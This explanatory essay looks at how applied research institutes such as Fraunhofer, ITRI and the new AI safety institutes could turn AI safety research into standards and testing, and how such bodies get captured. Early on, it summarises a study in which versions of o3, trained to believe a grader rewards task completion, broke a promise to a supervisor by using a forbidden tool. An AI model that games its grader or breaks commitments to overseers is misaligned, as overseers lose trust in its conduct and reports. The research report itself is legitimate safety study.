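# The role of publicly funded applied research institutes in AI safety

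## What applied research institutes do and what AI safety would ask of them

An applied research institute is a public or non-profit body that develops, tests or standardises technology for others to use. Examples include Germany's Fraunhofer, Taiwan's ITRI, South Korea's ETRI and Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In Europe, people often call them research and technology organisations (RTOs). Their work falls between that of universities and that of companies. AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, has produced many research papers but relatively few settled practices. Some governments have turned to these institutes, or to new bodies like them, for help.

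A method published in July 2026 illustrates the gap. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training reinforces whatever scores well. The model may end up pursuing what the grader rewards instead of what the developer wants, and nobody can tell which from its behaviour as long as the two agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers trained one copy of a model on fictional documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that wants honesty, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish only by using it. With a version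 of OpenAI's o3 from late in training, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards completion broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

No law requires developers to run this test, there is no agreed procedure for it, and no testing laboratory offers it as a service. Højmark and colleagues say only that they hope AI companies will start auditing their models for the problem. The test is hard to run. Their main experiment needed 36 separately retrained copies of each o3 version, and an OpenAI employee did most of the training because the versions were internal to the company. They also had to revise the recipe many times before it worked reliably, so failing to find the problem in a new model could mean either that the model does not have it or that the test was badly prepared. Someone would have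 to write the method up as a protocol, establish its error rates, check that two laboratories get the same result, and give companies a reason to submit to it. In older industries, applied research institutes do much of this work.

### The institutes and their neighbours

Research and technology organisations (RTOs) are loosely defined. *The contribution of RTOs to socio-economic recovery, resilience and transitions* (Larrue and Strauka, 2022), a paper for the OECD, describes them as non-profits that combine knowledge, skills and infrastructure to deliver research and development with public and industrial partners, though it says the group has "porous boundaries". *Impacts of European RTOs* (Arnold, Clark and Jávorka, 2010) offers a narrower test based on whether the institute receives base funding, which is public money it does not have to win project by project. The institute uses this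 money to build a capability before any customer asks for it. It then refines the capability in joint projects with companies, and later sells it in more routine forms such as consulting and licences.

How much base funding an institute needs is unsettled. Arnold and colleagues put base funding at 30 to 40% of income for Fraunhofer and its Dutch and Finnish counterparts, TNO and VTT, and at 10 to 15% for the Danish and Swedish institutes. In the later OECD sample, about half the organisations got less than 20% of their income from base funding. People in the sector describe an ideal mix of equal parts base funding, competitive grants and commissioned work, but Larrue and Strauka found many other mixes in practice.

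Universities are the easiest to distinguish from applied research institutes, since their main job is teaching and their researchers largely choose their own questions. KTH, a Swedish technical university, got about 3% of its income from industry. A regulator can order a company to do something, which an institute normally cannot. Private certifiers earn their income from conformity assessment, meaning checks on whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard or legal requirement. They often hold an accreditation, a formal recognition that they are competent to do these checks. National measurement institutes maintain a country's units and reference measurements. Their science is metrology, which covers how uncertain a result is and whether others can reproduce it.

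These categories overlap, though. Britain's National Physical Laboratory and the US standards institute NIST are measurement institutes that also do applied research, and several RTOs began as testing houses and later moved into research. An organisation's legal form is a poor guide to its category, so it is more useful to look at what it does and where its money comes from.

### The case for public money

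Governments usually justify base funding by market failure, meaning that buyers and sellers left to themselves would produce too little of something useful. Knowledge about how to build or test a thing spreads to competitors, which economists call a spillover. The company that pays for the knowledge therefore collects only part of the benefit and buys less than society would want. Arnold and colleagues add that private suppliers are unlikely to make up the shortfall. A consultancy with a technical lead has good reason to keep it secret, and most consultancies never gain one, because clients choose on price and will not pay for a supplier's future abilities.

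Another part of the argument is that equipment such as a pilot plant can cost more than any one user could justify, even when many users together would keep it busy. Even the institutes have particular difficulty raising money for test facilities, according to the European Union's lending bank, the EIB. For AI, the expensive items would be computing power and premises secure enough for a developer to let outsiders examine a model there.

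Some buyers also cannot judge quality. A hospital choosing between two AI systems sees little beyond the sellers' claims, so a careful developer may earn nothing for its care. The problem is worst with frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of what is now the AI Security Institute, noted that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, and that outsiders could not verify the results.

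One objection to subsidised institutes is that they crowd out private suppliers. An institute whose equipment and training were paid for by taxpayers can underbid a firm that had to pay for its own. Arnold and colleagues report that consultants and universities in many countries make this complaint, and respond with surveys in which customers of Swedish, Danish and German institutes said they went to institutes and universities for different things. The surveys address the universities' complaint but not the consultants' complaint about price, and the institutes' own European trade association paid for the study (as it did for the OECD paper). Stronger evidence comes from Britain, where industrial research associations drifted towards ordinary consultancy after the government withdrew their base funding. This suggests that the funding had been paying for something the market did not supply.

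The dispute is also legal, because European Union rules restrict public subsidy for "economic activity". The institutes' trade association, EARTO, has asked the European Commission for a clear safe harbour so that officials do not classify too much of the institutes' research that way.

In AI, the crowding-out objection comes with a rival plan for private auditing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors do most of the checking of frontier developers while governments set minimum standards and supervise the auditors. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and cannot adapt as fast as the industry, and that a single public examiner would concentrate a great deal of power. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that would do the auditing, so they have an interest in the outcome, but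 the point about staffing is hard to dismiss. A private market may be emerging anyway. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that in December 2026 six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord behind the deadline is nonbinding, according to a Semafor story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

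### Three channels into use

A standard is an agreed written specification of how to make, measure or manage something, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Members of a standards body first vote on a proposal, and a committee of experts then drafts the text. The experts' employers usually pay for their time, so organisations with staff to spare fill more of the seats. An institute can contribute trial measurements, a draft method or a comparison of results between laboratories, and it can send experts who have no product to defend. The committee then seeks consensus, meaning that no important party sustains a serious objection. After the standard is published, companies, purchasers or regulators start to use it.

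Members can vote the proposal down, and a well-organised minority can delay the draft or weaken it until it requires very little. Once the standard is published, any company can ignore it unless a regulator or a big customer insists. Many AI standards have already reached this stage. The Dutch institute TNO looked at 15 commonly used frameworks of AI standards, and TNO Vector's *Future-proof AI with a focus on societal impact* reports that they contain many norms but don't make clear who decides how to apply them. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, sets out plans to develop practices with industry that could later feed into formal standards, and says the institute does not want to impose requirements.

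**Testing services.** Testing starts with a protocol, a written account of what the laboratory will measure and how. The laboratory then needs access to the product. It can buy a kettle in a shop, but with a frontier model the developer decides how much access to give, from the public interface to the model's internal workings. The laboratory takes its measurements and reports the results, including how uncertain they are. The developer then repairs the fault, delays the release or carries on as before.

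A developer can therefore stop the process by refusing access, keeping the report confidential or not acting on it. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could only query a model and read its answers. Those with better access typically worked under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and the developer could influence the timing, the scope and what was made public. A testing body can also stop the process if its method is not good enough to support a conclusion either way.

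In **contract research**, a client, usually a company, brings a problem and the institute proposes a plan and a price. The contract settles who will own the results and who may publish them. The institute's staff do the work, often alongside the client's engineers. The client decides whether to commission the work and whether to use the results. An institute can turn down a contract, but one that depends on contract income will rarely do so.

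This channel works best when clients lack researchers of their own. Frontier developers have their own, but they sometimes want outside help. The channel worked well in the reward-seeking study, for which OpenAI let Apollo Research, an independent safety group, study its internal models. The two published an unflattering result together, though OpenAI could have refused at any step.

### AI safety institutes and the question of fit

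Since November 2023 governments have been setting up bodies specifically for AI safety. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, studied the British, American and Japanese ones and found that all three were technical, belonged to government and had no regulatory powers. Their main work is safety evaluation, including pre-deployment evaluation (testing a model before its developer releases it). They also do research, help with standards and connect governments, companies and foreign counterparts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten countries besides Britain. South Korea put its institute inside ETRI, the United States inside NIST and Britain inside a ministry.

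In the scheme that Arnold and colleagues use, these bodies look more like government laboratories, whose main job is to inform the state, than like RTOs. The British founding paper says that the institute will not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions. It also proposes that the institute act as a trusted go-between for developers, because competition law and trade secrets limit what they can tell each other. Araujo and colleagues record early criticisms that the new institutes might duplicate existing standards bodies and that their closeness to industry might affect their impartiality.

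It is uncertain whether the older model suits frontier AI, partly because there are very few developers. An institute that tests building materials can risk annoying a client, but an AI safety institute that loses one developer's cooperation may be unable to study a large part of the field. Developers also keep their AI models secret, so an outsider cannot simply buy one and take it apart.

Another difficulty is that a formal standard usually takes years to develop, while Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system. Test methods also become outdated. Højmark and colleagues doubt that their own will keep working on models capable enough to detect that someone has altered their beliefs. An institute might do better to standardise the parts that change more slowly, such as how to report uncertainty or what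 access an evaluator needs, and leave particular tests free to change.

The last problem is that much of the benefit of a search for dangerous behaviour goes to people outside the contract. A manufacturer that pays an institute to improve a weld gets a better weld, but a developer that pays for such a search gets a delay and some bad publicity if it succeeds. This makes contract research a weak instrument for AI safety. It is also a very clear case of spillover, which is an argument for public funding.

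### How capture happens

Public funding does not guarantee honest results. Capture occurs when a public body's work is skewed towards the interests of those it tests, serves or depends on, and it can happen without bribery or even bad faith. In the familiar case, the client pays the tester, and a tester that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. An experiment with auditors in Gujarat and a breast implant scandal both exposed this conflict.

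An institute that takes no fees from companies may still depend on them for access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (September 2026), Kelly relayed reports that the two companies would not let the institute test their new models. This dependence gives an evaluator a motive to go easy on a company, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether it had done so.

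Staff can have conflicts of interest too. The AI Security Institute lists a chief technology officer who used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and other senior staff who have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such hires are hard to avoid because so few people have worked on frontier models, and a former employee may know better than others where to look for problems. But staff may favour a company out of old loyalty or, perhaps a greater concern, because they hope to work there in future. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.

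Governments can also distort an institute's work through political direction. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes staff at the US centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, reporting informally to an office of the White House. That shows a channel of influence, but proving capture would require evidence that a finding or priority changed as a result. The four routes also call for different remedies, some of which conflict. For example, a legal right of access would free an institute from relying on the companies' goodwill but tie it more closely to the government that enforces the right.

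Judging whether an institute has turned research into practice therefore means asking what moved into regular use rather than only appearing in a report or press release, who paid, who could withhold or distort the result, and how good the evidence is. The quality of the evidence depends largely on whether it isolates additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the institute or the public money. Figures from the sector seldom do. Using a broad definition of an RTO, Arnold and colleagues put the yearly economic impact of Europe's institutes at €31.3 to €40.5 billion. Of that, €23 billion is the institutes' own turnover. The returns on their research, to themselves, their clients and everyone else, come to €12.9 billion over one year, a period they consider too short, and their model does not compare these results with what would have happened if Europe had spent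 the money another way.

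## Fraunhofer in Germany: research under contract to industry

The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft is Europe's largest applied research organisation, and other governments have often tried to copy it, as Britain did with its Catapult centres. Industry provides about 30% of the funding for Fraunhofer's core research, so Fraunhofer is a good test of what happens to research when paying clients have a large influence on it.

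In its annual report for 2025, Fraunhofer lists 75 institutes, more than 30,000 employees and total spending of €3.6 billion. Of this, €3.15 billion went to its core business, which Fraunhofer calls "contract research", although it includes work that no client ordered. Companies paid a record €966 million, made up of €768 million for research contracts and €198 million for licences. Competitive public grants and similar project money brought in €1,254 million, about 60% of it from German federal ministries. The remaining €930 million or so was base funding, 90% from the federal government and 10% from the states. Most of the spending outside the core business went to defence research, a cybersecurity centre, a battery plant and new buildings.

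Fraunhofer is a single non-profit association. Its institutes run their own budgets and choose their own projects but have no separate legal identity. A five-member executive board represents them all, and a senate supervises and advises the board. According to a 2026 OECD profile, the association's members elect the senate's 26 members, who come from science, industry and the public sector. Institute directors usually also hold a chair at a nearby university, which gives them access to students. Many of those students later take what they learned to companies, which Fraunhofer regards as one of its main forms of technology transfer.

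A typical contract is a one-off agreement between a company and an institute. *21st Century Manufacturing* (2013), a US National Research Council study of industrial support programmes, put the number of these contracts at 6,000 to 8,000 a year. The client pays the cost of the project plus about 15%, whether or not the research succeeds, and the institute signs a confidentiality agreement. Large firms use these contracts far more than small ones. According to the OECD, 36% of German manufacturers with at least 500 employees had research contracts with Fraunhofer in 2018, compared with 4% of those with 20 to 49 employees. Small firms more often took part in government-funded joint projects.

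### How base funding follows industry income

Headquarters gives some institutes more base funding than others. Klingner and Behlau, who both worked for Fraunhofer at the time, describe the 2012 rules in *Bridging the Gap Between Science and Industry*. Headquarters distributed 65% of the money by a formula that every institute could calculate for itself. Another 15% went to internal programmes for which institutes competed, 10% to equipment, and 10% to purposes the board chose, such as rescuing an institute in financial trouble. The National Research Council also describes a formula that covers nearly two thirds of the base funding and gives more to institutes with more outside income.

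Under the formula, each institute received:

- a fixed €0.6 million;
- 12% of its budget;
- 15% of its income from the European Union;
- 40% of its income from industry if industry supplied between 25% and 55% of its budget, and 10% outside that range.

Suppose an institute has a budget of €20 million, of which €8 million comes from industry. If it replaces €100,000 of grants from a German ministry with €100,000 of industry contracts, its budget stays the same size but its base funding rises by €40,000. A euro from industry is therefore worth €1.40 to the institute. A euro from the EU is worth €1.15, and a euro from a German ministry is worth €1.

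If its staff instead spend the same €100,000 worth of time on a question that nobody will pay for, such as the error rate of a new AI safety test, the institute has to cover the whole cost from its base funding and also forgoes the €40,000. This leaves it €140,000 worse off than working for a client would. To pay for the project from the industry bonus alone, it would need another €250,000 of contracts.

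The same rule also helps pay for unsponsored research, because institutes can spend the bonus as they choose. An institute with many clients has more unrestricted money for early ideas than one with few. The bonus rate drops to 10% once industry supplies more than 55% of the budget, which weakens the incentive to take on more client work.

Klingner and Behlau's chart does not show whether the 40% applied to all of an institute's industry income or only to the part above the 25% mark. The €40,000 in the example is the same either way. The second reading fits the 2011 totals better. The formula had about €276 million to distribute that year, and the fixed sums and the 12% would have used roughly €216 million, leaving about €60 million. Paying 40% on all industry income would have required at least €160 million. Fraunhofer may have changed the rates since then.

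Fraunhofer's *Finances*, a page about its funding model, presents the "pressure to acquire contracts" as a strength that encourages staff to think like entrepreneurs. It also treats industry income as a sign that Fraunhofer's research is useful, since companies seldom pay for work they do not want. This measure is reasonable but imperfect, because some of the "industry" money is public money that has passed through a company. The National Research Council quotes the research director of a Stuttgart filtration firm as saying in 1992 that Fraunhofer had helped his company get a government grant, without which it would have been very reluctant to hire the institute. Staff at another institute said they counted EU money as industry income when small firms received it and used it to pay for contracts.

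Pressure to find clients could also push institutes towards routine work. Klingner and Behlau write that Fraunhofer might earn "quick money" from certification, testing and consulting, but that this would move it away from science and into markets where private companies dominate. They add that Fraunhofer avoids relying on a few companies for much of its contract income. An institute that worked only for frontier AI developers could hardly avoid this. Some Fraunhofer institutes already test AI systems, but for a much wider range of clients.

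### Whether clients gain

Successful firms may be more likely to hire a Fraunhofer institute, so comparing its clients with other firms is weak evidence on its own that the research helped them. In *Do Companies Benefit from Public Research Organizations?*, Comin, Licht and colleagues (2019) tried to address this problem. They matched Fraunhofer's confidential project records, for contracts from 1997 to 2014, with the German part of the Community Innovation Survey, which tracks the performance of a large panel of firms. They could then compare each firm's spending at Fraunhofer with changes in its sales and productivity.

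Economists often deal with this kind of selection by looking for an "instrument", something that changes how much a firm spends at Fraunhofer but has no other effect on its growth. Comin and colleagues used a method from the econometrician Arthur Lewbel that constructs instruments from the data. They first predicted each firm's Fraunhofer spending from its other characteristics, such as its size. These predictions are less accurate for some kinds of firm than for others. Multiplying the prediction errors by the characteristics then produces a variable that can serve as the instrument.

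A hidden quality, such as good management, may lead firms both to hire Fraunhofer and to grow. The method works only if the link this creates between hiring and growth is equally strong across the kinds of firm being compared. Nobody can check this fully. A lottery for research contracts or a sudden change in who could apply would have given firmer evidence.

Comin and colleagues found that a 1% increase in the size of a firm's contracts raised its sales growth by 1.3 percentage points and its productivity growth by 0.8 points in the short run. Over 15 years, the effects accumulated to 18% for sales and 12% for productivity. These totals are consistent with the short-run figures, which would add up to 19.5 and 12 points if they held every year for 15 years. Summaries such as Foote (2019), in *Increasing Applied Research Contracts With a Public Research Organization by 1 Percent*, have caused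 some confusion by putting the 15-year totals in the headline. The researchers' VoxEU column gives 1.4 and 0.7 points, which come from the 2018 version of the paper.

The short-run effect is implausibly large if taken literally. A firm with sales of €10 million that spends €100,000 a year at Fraunhofer would gain €130,000 in sales by spending 1% more, which is only €1,000. The VoxEU column also gives a separate estimate in euros. Each euro spent at Fraunhofer adds about €13 to sales, so the same €1,000 would bring in €13,000. The two estimates agree only for a firm that spends about a tenth of its sales at Fraunhofer, and few firms can be doing that.

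The researchers' estimates for the whole economy have the same problem. In the column, they estimate that €0.68 billion of industry spending at Fraunhofer adds €2.2 billion to German output, slightly more than Fraunhofer's budget at the time. In the 2019 paper, they estimate that another €0.68 billion would raise productivity across the economy by 0.55%, which would have been worth around €18 billion a year. The study provides some evidence that clients benefit, but not a reliable estimate of how much.

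The study found stronger effects for firms that came back repeatedly, and for projects that developed new technology than for those that only applied existing technology. Clients also hired more graduates and earned a larger share of their sales from new products. A company that commissions a single routine test of an AI system is therefore very unlike the clients that gained most.

One of the four authors, Torben Schubert, had a stake in the subject. The listing for the earlier version, *Do Companies Benefit from Public Research Organizations?* (Comin, Licht and colleagues, 2018), gives his affiliations as Lund University's innovation research centre and Fraunhofer ISI, the Fraunhofer institute that studies innovation. This does not make the results wrong, but outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis because the project records are confidential.

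An older survey, reported in *Public Research and Industrial Innovations in Germany* (Beise and Stahl, 1998), suggests a more modest effect. It covered about 2,300 manufacturers and asked whether any of their recent innovations would have been impossible, or delayed by at least a year, without recent research at universities and other public institutions, which is close to asking directly about additionality. Only 8.5% of the innovating firms said yes, rising to 16% in industries that spend heavily on research. The products that depended on this public research made up less than 5% of all sales of new products.

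Within that small group, firms named Fraunhofer institutes more often than any others as the institutions that had mattered most, and they hardly mentioned the large national laboratories. Beise and Stahl think this is because Fraunhofer gets more of its money from industry. They also found that a firm's own research was the most important condition for benefiting from public research, so even a company that hires an institute for expertise it lacks needs some researchers of its own.

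The two studies can both be right. Beise and Stahl left out work that a firm could have done itself at greater expense, but a Fraunhofer contract that saves a company money or six months may well raise its sales. Their 8.5% is also a share of all innovating manufacturers with at least five employees, most of which had probably never hired Fraunhofer. And firms may not know how much a product depends on public research, especially if they copied it from a competitor. The survey suggests that innovations that depend on public research are uncommon, but many clients could still get good value from ordinary contracts.

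Estimates for the whole economy are even less certain. A 2022 study modelled the German economy with and without Fraunhofer and found that Fraunhofer contributes about 1.6% a year, according to *The World’s Largest Publicly Funded Applied Research Organization Contributes 1.6 Percent Annually*, a summary by the American think tank ITIF. The OECD calls what appears to be the same study an independent evaluation by the University of Strathclyde, but ITIF links to it as a discussion paper on Fraunhofer ISI's website. The OECD also reports a different model in which German output is 3.65% higher in the long run because of Fraunhofer. Fraunhofer itself, on a page promoting results of this kind, warns readers not to treat them as precise estimates.

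### MP3 and the value of owning part of a standard

Fraunhofer's best-known technology, MP3 audio compression, reached the public through an international standard. In 1987 a Fraunhofer institute in Erlangen and the local university began working on audio compression as part of a publicly supported European digital radio project. Their method discarded the parts of a recording that listeners barely notice and could cut the data to about a tenth.

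A compressed recording is useless unless the listener's device can decode it, so manufacturers needed to agree on a format. The Moving Picture Experts Group, a committee under the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, asked for proposals, combined the 14 it received into a few groups and ran listening tests. The design from Fraunhofer's group, which included the American telephone company AT&T and the French electronics firm Thomson, sounded better at low data rates, but a rival design from Philips and its partners was simpler to build. The committee accepted parts of both, and the standard came out in 1993 with three versions, or "layers". Layer 3, later known as MP3, combined much of the Fraunhofer group's method with a filter from the rival design. Digital radio stations used Layer 2, and MP3 became popular only when people began sharing music on the internet a few years later.

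Fraunhofer had a commercial interest in the standard on which it advised the committee, because it and its partners held patents that companies needed to make MP3 software and players. ISO allows patented methods in its standards if the owners offer licences on reasonable terms. In 1998 the owners demanded royalties from programmers who were giving away MP3 encoders, and other programmers responded by developing a free format, Ogg Vorbis. The listening tests and the competitors on the committee limited how far Fraunhofer could turn the standard to its own advantage. A committee would have less protection if only one institute understood the method.

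MP3 came into regular use, but it is harder to say how much of this would have happened without Fraunhofer. AT&T had been developing a similar method, and Philips and its partners already had a working alternative. Compressed digital music would probably have arrived anyway, perhaps later or with worse sound.

The MP3 licensing programme ended in 2017, but Fraunhofer had by then contributed to newer formats. Its most successful patent pools, in which several owners license their patents together, still cover audio and video. Fraunhofer says it puts the income into early-stage research. It also keeps a reserve of licence income, from which it took €60 million in 2025 to balance the budget and meet additional needs at the institutes.

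An AI safety test could also spread through a standard, but probably not for the commercial reasons that MP3 did. Manufacturers paid for MP3 because their customers wanted to play music. AI developers have little commercial reason to pay royalties on a safety test, so the public would probably have to fund the method and let anyone use it.

### Governance and the pull of short-term work

Critics have complained about how Fraunhofer's headquarters spends public money, and in 2020 members of parliament from the liberal FDP asked how much of the organisation's growing public funding went there instead of to research. The government replied in *Verwaltungs- und Personalkosten in der Zentrale der Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft* (Bundesregierung, 2020) that headquarters negotiates contracts, manages patents and supports spin-off companies for all the institutes, so it has more to do than the administration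 of an organisation that relies mostly on base funding. The government added that most of the growth in Fraunhofer's research budget had come from projects it had won itself.

A more damaging criticism came in 2023, when Germany's federal audit office objected to senior executives' spending on travel, hospitality and cars. The president stepped down that year. Nobody suggested that anyone had altered research results, but the dispute raised doubts about how closely the senate was watching the board. That oversight matters because one board is legally responsible for every institute.

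Close ties to industry pose a different kind of risk. The National Research Council reports that institute directors typically sit on the boards of German companies. These seats are a sensible way for a contract researcher to find clients and learn what they need, but they would create a serious conflict of interest if the institute had to judge whether one of those companies' products was safe.

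Clients also complain, mostly about paperwork. An executive at the construction firm Hilti, who had once worked at Fraunhofer, said that signing a contract could take months because both sides wanted rights to the results. Some smaller firms told interviewers that they found the contracts complicated and did not know whom to contact. At least some of the delay has a good reason. Klingner and Behlau explain that Fraunhofer needs to use what it learns in later projects, which it could not do if a client bought all the rights. An institute that tests AI systems would have to insist on similar rights if it wanted to use what it learned at one developer in its work with the next.

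For AI safety, the most important criticism of the Fraunhofer model is that it favours short projects with an early commercial result. The National Research Council describes such projects as typical of Fraunhofer and well suited to German manufacturers, which tend to improve their products in small steps. It also warns against giving Fraunhofer too much credit for Germany's industrial success. *Role of public research institutes in national innovation systems in industrialized countries* (Intarakumnerd and Goto, 2018) compares Fraunhofer with institutes in four other countries and concludes that all of them must balance contract work against longer-term research of their own.

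Fraunhofer answers that base funding exists for this purpose. Its early history supports the argument. Beise and Stahl recount that Fraunhofer struggled to find money after its foundation in 1949 and survived the late 1950s only because the Defence Ministry became its main customer. The federal research ministry began regular support in 1968. More recently, Fraunhofer told the German parliament that it would use an extra €67 million a year of base funding partly for projects that might lead to disruptive innovations. Its internal competitions also deliberately include high-risk topics.

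These programmes make long-term work possible, but an institute director still has to balance the budget. Several years of losses can lead to closure, although this is rare. In 2025 Fraunhofer introduced an indicator of whether each institute can survive under its funding model. The indicator covers long-term scientific prospects as well as current finances. That year, project funding from the federal government fell by 11%, while industry's share of the funding for contract research rose to 31%.

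## Taiwan's ITRI and Britain's Catapult centres: spin-offs and an attempt to copy Fraunhofer

Fraunhofer sells research to companies that already exist and know roughly what they need. In the early 1970s Taiwan had no such companies in semiconductors. Foreign manufacturers ran assembly and testing plants there, and one small local firm made simple transistors. The government therefore used an institute to create the companies.

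In 1973 Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs merged three of its laboratories to form the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). According to the Asterisk magazine essay *The Institute Behind Taiwan’s Chip Dominance*, ITRI began with 400 employees, only ten of whom had doctorates. The minister, Sun Yun-suan, insisted that it report to his ministry rather than the government's science council, which made ITRI answerable for economic results.

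### From a licence to TSMC

Sun planned to buy an existing technology. His adviser Pan Wen-yuan was a Chinese-American engineer at the US electronics company RCA. According to the trade publication DIGITIMES, the government approached 14 American chip companies and found RCA's terms the best, with a licence fee of $3.5 million. Asterisk puts the deal at $10 million, which may include the training and the plant. RCA's manufacturing process was already out of date but therefore thoroughly tested. It made CMOS chips, a low-power type that then had about a tenth of the market and later about half.

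The fullest account of what followed is the US National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute*, which draws on interviews with many of the people involved. RCA supplied process designs, product specifications, testing methods and cost accounting, and agreed to train ITRI's engineers for six to twelve months. According to *Chintay Shih*, the IT History Society's profile of one of those engineers, ITRI signed the agreement on 5 March 1976 and sent 19 engineers that April. RCA trained 37 in all, some in chip design in New Jersey and others in manufacturing in Ohio, quality control in California or equipment management in Florida.

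Meanwhile ITRI built a pilot plant, which began trial production in 1977. The returning engineers ran it and taught colleagues who had stayed at home. Robert Tsao, one of the trainees, told the Computer History Museum (2012) that the purpose was "to transfer over an industrial technology" and not just to do research. He meant that ITRI had to learn to mass-produce chips at a reasonable cost.

The team judged the transfer by the plant's yield, the share of its chips that worked. RCA had guaranteed at least 17%. The plant reached 70 to 80%, which Tsao attributed to newer equipment and staff who were greatly overqualified for factory work. RCA's own factories had a yield of 50%, according to Asterisk. Few transfers of research into practice have such a clear test of success, and there is no agreed equivalent yet for AI safety methods.

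Private companies still thought chipmaking too risky, despite investment incentives and ITRI's technical help, so in 1980 the government created United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) and took 44% of the shares. UMC received much of ITRI's chipmaking equipment and 31 of its staff, including managers for testing, sales, quality control and circuit design. ITRI also helped build UMC's first factory and found its first customer, a Taiwanese watchmaker.

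By the mid-1980s Taiwan had small firms that designed chips but had nowhere local to make them. Morris Chang, who had spent more than 20 years at Texas Instruments before becoming head of ITRI, led the creation of a company that would manufacture other firms' designs and sell no chips of its own. People in the industry had discussed this idea for years and generally thought it would lose money. ITRI set up a more advanced plant in 1986 and transferred it the next year, along with about 130 staff, to the new company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The government took 40% of the shares and the Dutch electronics company Philips took 26.6%. Philips also licensed its manufacturing process to TSMC, bought its chips and shielded it from patent lawsuits through its own agreements with other companies.

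Tsao, who became chairman of UMC, later said that ITRI had spent $100 million on the plant, leased it to TSMC for $2 million and given TSMC $7 million towards its costs. He ran a rival company and so had a motive to stress this help, although UMC had begun in much the same way.

ITRI used the method again when about 200 of its people moved to the memory-chip maker Winbond and, in 1994, 310 moved to another chip company, Vanguard. The transfers worked because the engineers who knew how to run a process moved with it, often along with the machines, and brought knowledge that a licence could not have conveyed. Ding-Hua Hu, one of the original team, recalled that each machine had its own quirks and that operators had to make small adjustments by judgement.

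### Staff who were meant to leave

Spin-offs were the most visible route out of ITRI, but many more people left by changing jobs. According to Asterisk, ITRI aimed for 15% of its staff to leave each year, and about 85% of those who left joined Taiwanese firms. By the late 1990s, about 40% of managers at companies in the neighbouring Hsinchu Science Park had worked at ITRI. The National Academies put the number of people who moved into industry between 1973 and 2008 at 13,000, while Intarakumnerd and Goto give 22,000 over 30 years.

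ITRI could withstand losing so many people partly because of conscription. Graduates could work there for at least four years instead of doing ordinary military service, and this option brought in about 400 of them a year. Few public institutes elsewhere have a comparable supply of recruits.

High turnover also helps only if people go where the institute wants them to. By 2011 employers in China and Singapore were reportedly offering five times ITRI's pay, while a government decree capped its top researchers' pay at about $5,500 a month. ITRI's chairman complained of a "talent drain", even though turnover was only about 10%, less than the institute had once aimed for.

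Staff mobility would be useful but awkward for an AI safety institute. An evaluator who joins a developer may improve its testing, and probably brings more practical knowledge than a published protocol could. But an evaluator who hopes for such a job has a conflict of interest. ITRI largely avoided this problem because its main task was to help companies, and its engineers seldom had to judge the firms that might hire them.

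### How far ITRI's success can be generalised

Private firms refused to invest in 1980, which is good evidence that Taiwan's chip industry would at least have started later without ITRI, though how much later is unclear. Asterisk notes that other East Asian economies also grew rich in this period and that it is hard to say how much of Taiwan's growth was due to the institute. Many details of this history come from people who built their careers on the project and remember it fondly.

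ITRI's later record is more mixed. Taiwan made biotechnology a priority in 1982, and 30 years later the National Academies doubted that the modest results had justified the investment. In 1993 ITRI organised an alliance of companies to raise $500 million for a flat-screen factory, but the members could not agree which technology to use and the alliance broke up. A notebook computer project went much better. ITRI drafted a specification for a common design, 46 companies joined, and the resulting prototype led to standard parts that Taiwanese manufacturers could mass-produce.

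By early 2012 ITRI had formally spun off 162 companies. Its venture capital arm typically funded about a third of the proposed spin-offs, and about three in ten of those it funded succeeded. If these rates are typical, about one proposal in ten became a success with the fund's backing. TSMC's success is therefore a poor guide to what a government should expect from a spin-off programme.

ITRI also came into conflict with the industry it had created. When it began developing more advanced chips in 1990, UMC's chairman objected that ITRI's subsidised spin-offs would compete unfairly with existing firms. Asterisk reports that the ministry cancelled ITRI's guaranteed annual budget in 1993. According to the National Academies, the legislature halved the budget in 1994 after complaints that ITRI was helping mature industries that no longer needed public money. Companies that had outgrown the institute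 could thus weaken it through politics, even if they had no power over its research.

ITRI was most useful when it knew more about making chips than any Taiwanese firm did. Once companies had strong research departments of their own, it became mainly a service provider. Frontier AI developers already know more about their models than any public institute does, so an institute that tried to work with them would start in roughly the position ITRI had reached by the 1990s.

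Comparing ITRI with other institutes gives some idea of which of its features matter. Between 2013 and 2016, Intarakumnerd and Goto interviewed staff at five institutes: ITRI, Fraunhofer, NIST in the United States, Australia's national science agency CSIRO, and AIST, a large Japanese institute under the economy ministry. The table uses their figures, except for Fraunhofer's income from industry.

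| Institute | Government money not tied to projects | Income from industry | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer | about a third | about 30% | 60% of researchers on contracts of three to five years |
| ITRI | none | 35% | fewer than half stay until retirement |
| CSIRO | 60% | under 20% | 4% leave each year, mostly for universities |
| AIST | 63% | about 4% | most researchers have tenure |
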